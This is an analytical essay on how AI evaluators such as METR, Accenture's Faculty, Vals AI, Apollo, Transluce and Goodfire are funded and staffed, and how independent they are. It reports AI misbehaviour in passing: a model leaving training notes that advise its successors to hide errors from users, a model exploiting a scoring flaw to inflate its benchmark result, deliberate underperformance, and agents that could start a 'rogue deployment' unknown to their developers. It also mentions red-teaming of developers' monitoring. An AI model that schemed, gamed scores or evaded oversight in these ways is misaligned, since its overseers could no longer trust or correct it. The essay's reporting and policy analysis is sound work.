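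However, METR could not buy access to an unreleased model from anyone but its developer. Several developers have also let METR use their models for research outside evaluations. A developer could quietly end that access, and METR would lose research as well as its next evaluation. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with companies that pay it nothing, and it wrote in its appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

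In November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation for which some of its staff had spent several months inside Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. According to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is some evidence that METR will say awkward things about a company that can deny it access. The evidence would be stronger if the finding were plainly bad for business, but a company preparing to sell shares may not object to a report that its products are improving quickly.

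### Research between evaluations

METR's list of updates shows no new company assessment between 26 March and 8 May 2026. In April, METR published a study of how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning and another on progress in automating AI research. Its staff were also surveying 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

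Donors want this research for its own sake, so keeping a specialist through a gap in demand costs METR less than it would cost a firm that sells only evaluations. Some of the research also makes later tests cheaper or better. In the spring METR released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit has used it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Developers seem unlikely to pay for other projects, such as the randomised trial in which METR found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

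Grants can also let an evaluator work independently of developers' release schedules. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

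METR thinks that, for risks of this kind, repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising than examining each model at launch. Periodic assessments would also be easier to staff, because an evaluator that sets its own dates can avoid examining four companies in the same fortnight, although it still needs all four to agree.

The weak point is that researchers are already busy with other work. When a developer offers ten days with a new model, someone has to drop a half-finished study. Donors can make this harder by tying their money to a particular project, since an evaluator can't freely move such a grant to an unforeseen incident. Gifts made through METR's main donation page carry no restrictions, which makes them more useful in an emergency than a larger grant with a fixed purpose.

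### Hiring people whom developers also want

METR explained in its forum appeal that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. People who can follow such arguments could usually work for a developer instead. In the same appeal, METR wrote that its main constraint was growing its team, and that fundraising partly limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

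By the summer of 2026, Barnes thought METR's main difficulty had shifted from money to hiring. She told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's Chinese account of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). There was far more work than METR could cover. It had about 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also reports.

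Pay at METR has risen steeply. The 2024 tax filing lists 11 paid officers and key employees, none of whom received more than $275,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations. By 2026, METR was advertising a research post at $250,000 to $450,000 and was willing to pay exceptional candidates much more (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*). Ottenheimer reports that a post in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, offered up to $578,583.

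METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top developers. The word "base" matters because a developer can also offer shares that may multiply in value, and a nonprofit has none to give.

Barnes's two accounts are easier to reconcile when the cost of raises for existing staff is included. Suppose an evaluator pays 40 people $400,000 each and can attract ten more only by offering $450,000. If it raises everyone to the same level, the ten recruits cost $4.5 million in salaries and the raises cost another $2 million, so each additional person costs $650,000. Past a certain point, another million dollars pays for so few additional people that an evaluator with plenty of money could still reasonably describe itself as short of staff.

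METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and about 30 in April 2026, so it grew slowly after receiving the Audacious money. By October it had grown to somewhere below 50. METR says that donors' support and strong interest from candidates helped. It recruited from doctoral programmes and gave some contractors full-time jobs. Training new people, unlike hiring from another evaluator, adds to the whole field's capacity.

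Some people also leave developers for METR. Benton (2026) announced such a move in September in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, and argued that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. Evidently, believing in the mission can make up for some of the lost income. Recruits like Benton bring METR valuable knowledge of how a developer works, but they will usually also have friends at that developer.

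### Redwood's revenue and the risk of non-renewal

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses Redwood Research, the nonprofit that worked with METR at OpenAI, to show how fragile grant funding can be. It reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024.

The 2024 figure is right. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows revenue of $22,100 after rounding and spending of $2.92 million. The 2023 figure also fits Redwood's accounts. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a summary for grant seekers, records spending of $12.6 million that year, while assets fell only from $14 million to $12 million. Redwood must therefore have taken in roughly $10 million.

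But a fall in revenue of more than 99% doesn't mean that Redwood lost nearly all its means of support. Suppose a donor gives a nonprofit $9 million for three years without conditions, and the nonprofit spends $3 million a year:

| Year | Revenue recorded | Spending | Left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| 2 | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 3 | $0 | $3 million | $0 |

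The nonprofit's revenue falls to zero in the second year and stays there, but its work continues as before. The nonprofit is in danger at the end of the third year.

Redwood's finances at the end of 2024 resembled those in the middle row. It had about $6.5 million after debts, enough for a little over two years at that year's rate of spending. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that a grant cycle may simply have ended, and notes that the filing doesn't name the donors.

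Redwood did shrink, though its revenue alone exaggerates the decline, which was partly an accounting effect. In 2023 it spent about $7.5 million on its own operations, excluding $5.1 million in grants to others. Its total spending in 2024 was less than half of that $7.5 million.

For an evaluator deciding how many people to employ, the date its grants come up for renewal matters more than last year's revenue, because it hires people indefinitely with money that runs out on a known date. If one donor covers the whole budget and has a 20% chance of not renewing, the evaluator has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. With ten equal donors who decide independently, each with the same 20% chance of leaving, the expected loss is still 20% of the budget, but the chance of losing more than half the budget is about 0.6%.

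Donors often don't decide independently, especially in a field where a few supply much of the money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants ended, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article also describes Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation whose founder lived off savings between six-month grant cycles. Coefficient Giving declined the founder's request for $1 million. METR's long list of donors offers some protection, but a scandal involving METR could still drive many of them away at once.

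Grants also tend to follow attention. The Audacious award came 11 months after the Bletchley summit and more than two years after Barnes began the work. The $71 million was timelier. Donors promised it before the developers' pledges of September 2026, and seem to have promised most of it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July. But METR could not use it to add experienced investigators by the autumn.

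### David Sacks and the question of ties

In September 2026, after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, David Sacks publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros*. El Destape also reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders are connected to effective altruism.

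In its published answer to such complaints, METR says it takes no money from developers or their employees, reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. According to its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, METR also "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This answers the charge of direct payment, but it answers Sacks's complaint about investors less fully, because the ban on donations covers a developer's employees and does not mention its shareholders.

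The writer Kevin Bass made a more elaborate version of the charge that month. He argued that the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, supports METR through the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz has said he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Coefficient's chief executive has said the shares did not go to Coefficient. Neither organisation appears on METR's list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". A foundation with a large stake in Anthropic would have a financial interest in favourable reports, but the funding chain Bass describes does not show that anyone influenced METR's findings.

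The personal ties are better documented, because METR has disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have dated or lived with.

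Accountancy can have strict rules on conflicts of interest because a firm can easily find another qualified accountant. METR could adopt part of this practice by keeping staff with close ties to a developer off that developer's assessments. But if a quarter of 20 testers had close ties to Anthropic, only 15 could work on its assessments. Managing conflicts properly therefore requires spare staff, and METR is already short of them.

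### Whether access or capacity holds METR back

METR had no formal arrangements for evaluation or access when it published *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement about its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits for informal trials. METR wanted formal commitments and worried that people would mistake the trials for official oversight.

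METR admitted at the time that it was also short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of all the leading developers at short notice. But it argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information held it back more, particularly for tasks that take little labour, such as reviewing a draft safety policy or placing one employee inside a company to observe. METR thought it would be misleading for a developer to blame the lack of outside testing on a lack of competent testers.

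Events in 2026 support much of this argument. In March, one METR employee red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks. Both projects achieved a lot with very little labour, and the obstacle to such work had been a lack of permission.

As permission became easier to get, though, staff time began to run out, because better access brings in more work and makes each project longer. Suppose twenty testers each work 220 days a year, for a total of 4,400 person-days. If a remote test takes 60 person-days, they can do 73 a year, so when developers offer only ten, access is the limit. If an investigation inside a company takes six people eight weeks, or 240 person-days, the same testers can do only 18 a year. Staff time would then be the limit if six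 developers each wanted four investigations a year, or 24 in total.

Barnes's complaint in the summer of 2026 that METR could not cover the work is therefore compatible with METR's earlier position. Access still limited what METR could publish, and more staff would not have changed that. In November, Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

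Access can also end sooner than a grant. Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR in September ran for eight weeks, according to Protos, while METR's funding commitments could support its present staff for a couple of years. Donors can keep a team together when a developer refuses access, but they can't make the developer restore it.

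METR had asked developers to agree formally to evaluations, but it foresaw that it might be too busy to run some of them. In that case, it expected that both sides would want to say publicly that the developer had done its part and that the missing tests were METR's fault.

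## Accenture and Vals AI: evaluators supported by other business

A consultancy can keep paying its AI testers in a month with little evaluation work by assigning them to other clients' projects. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, 9,000 clients and $70 billion in yearly revenue, so losing one evaluation contract would barely affect its finances. Unlike METR, it doesn't have to persuade donors to renew their support. But its testers may get out of practice while they work on other projects, and the firm may hesitate to criticise a developer whose products it also sells.

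### The agreement of 18 September 2026

The main terms of the partnership appear in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and in a press release Accenture issued the same day. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work. Its staff will work inside Anthropic, where they will evaluate and red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, which means checking whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic pays for this directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will work with other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers "in similar capacities".

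It is hard to tell what the billion dollars will buy. Anthropic says the money is for "building capacity in this area", while Accenture writes of investing "in AI safety" and, in its subheading, "in building AI safely", which could include a good deal of ordinary product work. The two sums may also overlap. If Anthropic counts its fees to Accenture as investment, and Accenture counts the salaries it pays out of those fees, the companies could report $2 billion after spending half as much. Both companies also only "expect" to invest, which does not guarantee that they will. Accenture's release ends with a legal notice, standard in American press releases, that lists "expects" among the words that guarantee nothing.

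One billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. The illustrative budget for METR assumes that each specialist costs $600,000 a year, including computing and premises. At that rate, $200 million would pay for about 330 people, more than six times METR's staff. Accenture promises only "a dedicated team" and gives no head count or fee. Perhaps most of the money will go on computing, training and software.

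Accenture's release also doesn't cover what happens if Anthropic orders fewer evaluations. It mentions no minimum contract, notice period or standing fee, and the five years apply to the investment, so they don't oblige Anthropic to keep ordering. If Anthropic halved its order in the second year, Accenture alone would decide whether to keep the team together. A contract for reserve capacity would state how many evaluators Anthropic must fund even when it has no work for them.

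### Moving specialists to other clients

A consultancy can make money by keeping a specialist through a gap in evaluation work. If a specialist costs $33,000 a month and a bank pays $45,000 for a month of their time, the firm earns $12,000 a month while it waits for the next evaluation. It has no financial reason to let the specialist go, however long the gap lasts.

Getting the specialist back is difficult. Suppose the firm has 60 testers on six-month projects that end at random dates. In any two weeks, about one in 13 finishes, which frees four or five people. To find eight people at two weeks' notice without taking anyone off a project early, the firm would need a pool of 104.

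It could instead offer clients a lower price in return for the right to recall staff at short notice. As an illustration, if 12 testers each bill $540,000 a year and the discount is 10%, the reserve costs $648,000 a year, whereas keeping them idle would cost about $4.8 million. The best argument for using a diversified firm is that it can hold a reserve for, in this example, less than a seventh of the cost of idle staff, while somebody other than a donor or a developer pays most of the salaries.

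The saving is worth much less if testers return out of practice. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the best guide is what their other work involves. Faculty developed the Early Warning System that Britain's National Health Service used during the Covid-19 pandemic, a project that required statistics and software engineering, which evaluators also need. A security consultant who attacks a bank's AI agents practises much of what red-teaming requires. Alignment assessment has fewer equivalents elsewhere. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic expects outside evaluators to recognise when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned, and forecasting hospital admissions doesn't exercise that skill.

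The models also change quickly. A tester who left for a bank after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and returned for GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, along with whatever colleagues learned from testing them.

When one developer needs less testing, a consultancy could move its testers to another. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI labs. But developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop someone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic already works under a similar restriction, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic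 on other projects can't see the team's work. So a consultancy can move its testers more freely to banks and hospitals, but they will learn less about the newest models there.

The firm could reserve one day a week for evaluation research while the specialist is working for the bank. The bank would pay for four days out of five, or $36,000 a month, and the firm's monthly profit on the specialist would fall from $12,000 to $3,000. A manager with quarterly targets may well cancel the research day before making other cuts.

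Anthropic could check for lost skills fairly cheaply by planting known flaws in a test system and comparing the number that returning staff find with the number found by colleagues who stayed. If it did this before a launch, it would also learn how much retraining time to allow.

### Vals AI and the market for benchmarks

Vals AI's commercial work is closer to safety evaluation than most of Accenture's. The startup builds benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. It announced a $40 million funding round in August.

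Vals AI has grown much faster than METR, which suggests that funding lets an evaluator hire quickly when the skills it needs are more common, though small companies can also multiply in size more easily. If 30 employees cost $400,000 each, the company spends $12 million a year, and its new investment would last more than three years without any sales. Unlike METR's donors, its investors want a return, so they would probably support the company through a year with few safety commissions but urge it to spend that year on more profitable work.

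Some of the skills carry over. Anyone who runs benchmarks has to keep the answers from leaking into training data, check that the grading is sound and notice when a model has exploited a flaw in the scoring, as GPT-5.4 did when METR tested it, which inflated its result. Customers choosing between models also want fresh scores after each release, so the work keeps testers up to date. But an industry benchmark generally measures how well a model does when it is trying to help. A safety tester has to find out the most a model can do even though it may be refusing or deliberately underperforming, and a red-teamer has to defeat its safeguards. A law firm choosing an assistant has little reason to pay for either kind of test.

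A big launch also brings in commercial customers and commissions for safety evaluations in the same week, so a benchmark company has the fewest people to spare when a developer wants them. Accenture's hospital projects don't depend on launch dates and would be easier to interrupt, but testers learn less from them. A diversified firm will often have to choose between work that keeps its testers' skills up to date and work that leaves them free when developers need them.

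Higher commercial rates may also draw testers away from safety work. Suppose a company earns $3,000 a day from a tester's commercial work and $2,000 from safety work. A safety evaluation that takes 160 person-days then costs the company $160,000 in lost income. It might accept that loss for its reputation or because its founders care about safety, but a growing company with new investors will find the loss harder to justify each year.

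Commercial demand increases the supply of people who can test models if companies hire from outside the field rather than from other evaluators. My guess is that most of Vals AI's 22 or so recruits came from outside, from places like banks and software companies, because so few people work at the specialist evaluators that even a handful of departures would be noticed. Even so, more benchmark builders won't relieve a shortage of virologists or alignment researchers unless someone pays to train them.

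### The client-pays problem in finance

An evaluator with other income can more easily risk losing a client. Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A firm with 9,000 other clients should feel less of that pressure, though the history of Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, is a reason to doubt this.

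Andersen audited Enron, a Texan energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. This was roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the account. But losing it would have damaged the careers of the Houston partners who ran it. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an internal expert, from the account after Enron complained. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

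A firm's overall size therefore protects its judgement only if the people who make the judgement are secure too. Andersen also had an enormous reputation to protect, but lost it. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it had nearly ceased to exist by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for the audit.

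The credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch to grade the mortgage securities the banks were selling. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade, so competition rewarded leniency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year, 83% were eventually downgraded. Fees don't explain all of this, because the agencies also relied on statistical models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

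In June 2008 the three credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for a preliminary review whether or not the bank then hired them. If AI evaluators did the same, a developer could no longer avoid paying the evaluators whose preliminary reviews were less favorable, but it could still give its next contract to a more lenient one. Anthropic can hire several evaluators, which makes it harder for any one of them to hide a fault but also lets Anthropic drop the strictest.

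In one respect, AI evaluators are in a weaker position than Andersen was. Enron was a listed company, so American law required it to have an outside auditor. Anthropic can end an awkward relationship with embedded evaluators without replacing them, because no law requires it to have any.

### Accenture's business selling Claude

Accenture already had other business with Anthropic when it became an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt its Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a jointly funded centre for designing more of them. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this Anthropic's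 largest deployment. It was still the largest when Accenture became an evaluator, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

The sales business has since grown. Accenture plans to certify 50,000 employees on Claude, and the number of certified staff affects a firm's standing in Anthropic's partner network, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches 4 Role-Based Certifications And Partners With Pearson On Verified Assessment*.

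A rough calculation suggests that Accenture earns more from selling Claude-related work to clients than from its evaluation work for Anthropic. If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. If the 30,000 staff trained on Claude each bring in the company average of about $88,000 a year, and a tenth of that depends on Claude, the client business is worth about $260 million a year. The tenth is a guess, but the evaluation fee is probably much less than $200 million. A severe report could put both sums at risk, because Anthropic might not renew the contract and Accenture's clients might hesitate to use a product it had recommended.

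The two businesses also overlap in Accenture's leadership. Marc Warner runs Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, praised both deals in the announcements. NPR noted that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked Accenture for comment, the firm referred it to the press releases.

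Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This weakens its motive to protect Anthropic in particular, because a client that lost confidence in Claude might buy a rival's model through Accenture instead. Accenture still has an interest in businesses trusting AI generally, but its clients would be furious if it had overlooked a dangerous fault in a model they were using. Warner also told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. However, Andersen's partners could have made the same arguments in 2000, and such arguments carry more weight when evaluators report through their own chain of command and their bonuses don't depend on sales.

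Anthropic's control over publication makes the conflict worse. It told Reuters in October that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms while they learn how its models operate. Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were then at an early stage and gave them narrower access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, therefore started with less freedom to publish than METR, which refuses Anthropic's money. If Accenture's first report is favourable, readers will struggle to tell whether that is because Anthropic's practices are good, because it paid Accenture or because it edited the report.

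### The researchers' letter and Anthropic's view of its own arrangement

The researchers' letter of 18 September, signed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, calls for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, it asks that evaluators have no other significant business with developers, that their pay not depend on their findings, and that AI companies not own or govern them. The letter also calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to developers and be protected from retaliation, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper reported that the letter had more than 200 signatures by October.

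Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and nothing in the announcements suggests that its fee depends on what it finds. It appears to fail the condition on other business. Enron's fees were a small part of Andersen's revenue, so a few hundred million dollars could be "significant" even to a firm with revenue of $70 billion. Anthropic's own test is looser. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes that test, but a Faculty team funded by Anthropic and working in its offices might not.

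A strict reading of the letter would exclude most firms large enough to keep testers on staff when demand falls. PwC plans to certify 30,000 people on Claude, and Deloitte and KPMG 15,000 each. Vals AI would have to show how much of its income comes from developers. A narrower rule, closer to Sarbanes-Oxley, would let a consultancy evaluate any developer whose products it doesn't sell. That would keep some big firms available, but Accenture would still have to choose between selling Claude and evaluating it.

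Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but it still wants pooled or government funding in the long term, as it had proposed in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* had recommended a common fund at least a year earlier, on the grounds that philanthropy was unpredictable and too small to support the field.

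Anthropic's candour is welcome, but its promise to change the funding in the long term commits it to little without a date or a condition for the change. A new payer would also solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still make money by persuading businesses to use Claude even if a pooled fund paid its evaluation fee.

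## OpenAI's four pilot assessments: evaluation bought project by project

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside the company. The agreements are pilots. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, whereas Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest over five years. A project contract pays at most for the weeks it covers, and the evaluator has to commit staff before it knows whether the developer will want another project.

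### What OpenAI agreed with each evaluator

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

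Apollo specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will investigate whether training encourages scheming, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes during training that advised its successors to hide errors from users. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo had tested that model for its July release and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. The two results are compatible, but an evaluator who tests only the model's behaviour, without seeing training records, may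 never learn about the notes.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

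| Evaluator | Length and staff | Payment | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Four months, six people | Computing; any fee is unclear | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Unclear | No fee, under METR's own rule | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | A report on released models only, after redactions |
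| Goodfire | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings as the work progresses |

Transluce has disclosed its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The pilot gives Transluce access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about any such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

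That last restriction is serious because some of the worst behaviour of 2026 came from agents running inside OpenAI. If Transluce found a grave fault in an internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

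### Who pays for the work

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and lends the team equipment and desks. METR has a policy of refusing developers' money. Both teams must therefore pay salaries from donations or other income, even though their work may save OpenAI from an expensive mistake.

It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo a fee. OpenAI is providing tools and computing, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as an organisation that OpenAI contracted. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had set out the company's general approach a year earlier. According to Stan Ventures, assessors receive funding or subsidised computing regardless of their results, so under that policy OpenAI could be compensating Apollo with money,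 computing or both.

If Apollo gets only computing, its backers are making a sizeable gift by paying for the labour. Six people working for four months is two person-years, which would cost $800,000 at an illustrative $400,000 a year per employee.

Free computing is also worth less to an evaluator than its price suggests. It lets the evaluator run more tests on OpenAI's models, but it can't be used to pay salaries, and an evaluator without cash would have to close however much computing it had.

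Apollo and Transluce both have other work between projects. Apollo tests models before release for several developers, does its own research on scheming and promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. Its early backers included Open Philanthropy, which also funded METR's founding team. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates AI incidents, publishes research and makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents have done. If either product sells well, the income could help pay testers when there are few projects, as benchmark sales can at Vals AI.

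Goodfire can best afford to lose a contract. It had raised about $200 million from investors, and The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence that it values its autonomy, but a possible future sale still gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. This conflict of interest matters less than it would if Goodfire were vouching for OpenAI's safety to the public, because its pilot is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers.

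### What short contracts do to a small evaluator

An evaluator funded only by project fees would have to cover a full year's costs from the weeks of work it sold. If a specialist costs C a year and the evaluator sells w weeks of their time, it has to charge C/w a week to break even.

Transluce's pilot and its intended follow-on with OpenAI would together fill 14 weeks. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year and has no other paid work, the break-even price is about $28,600 a week. With 48 weeks of paid work, it falls to about $8,300. A developer comparing the two quotes might well think the first evaluator greedy, but the difference covers the cost of staying available between projects. Transluce doesn't face this problem because it charges OpenAI nothing, but a commercial firm with the same schedule would.

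Fees also don't free up staff for other work that arrives at the same time. Suppose an evaluator has 30 employees, 15 of whom can lead or carry out a model assessment. Sending six of those 15 to a developer takes a fifth of the staff but two-fifths of the people who can do assessments. If testing a model before release takes four researchers, the evaluator can now handle two launches at once instead of three. Apollo may have to choose between launches in this way. It assessed Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and other developers are unlikely to postpone their launches until Apollo's team finishes its work at OpenAI.

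Transluce also can't easily rotate people, because OpenAI has to approve each employee in advance, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce needed one of them for another developer's release test, it would have to find a replacement and wait for OpenAI's approval, and even a week's delay would take up a sixth of a six-week project.

The planned follow-on project could also leave Transluce's team waiting between projects. The first six weeks end around the middle of January, so if the next project began in March, the team would have a gap of about six weeks, which is too short for most other embedded work. For a team of four, that wait would cost about $185,000 at the same illustrative rate. Transluce also can't safely promise the same people to another developer in March. Its agreement with OpenAI is only a statement of intent, with the details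 still open, so OpenAI has first claim on the team's time but wouldn't have to pay if it changed its mind. Donors can cover the cost of waiting, but a contract could reasonably require the developer to pay some of it if it cancelled.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also provide for "cool off periods". If one kept a six-person team from working with rival developers for three months after a project, and the evaluator had no other work for them, the wait would cost $600,000, or three-quarters of the cost of a four-month project with the same team. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason for such a rule, but a small evaluator would need to include the wait in its price.

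Longer contracts would ease most of these problems, but they would also commit more of the field's few specialists to one company. An evaluator might do better with a guaranteed minimum of work each year and some freedom over the dates.

### Apollo's dispute over scope

By early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thought Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

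Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae, Chen said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

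Chen's choice of run is sensible if OpenAI can offer only one. Its largest run is a natural place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and METR's assessment also concentrates on the largest run. But Apollo's conclusions are supposed to be broader. One claim it is testing is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear counterexample from anywhere in the company would disprove that claim, but confirming it would require examining a great deal of internal use. With narrow access, Apollo can therefore find a problem but can't convincingly rule one out, so OpenAI has its own reason to widen the scope if it expects good results.

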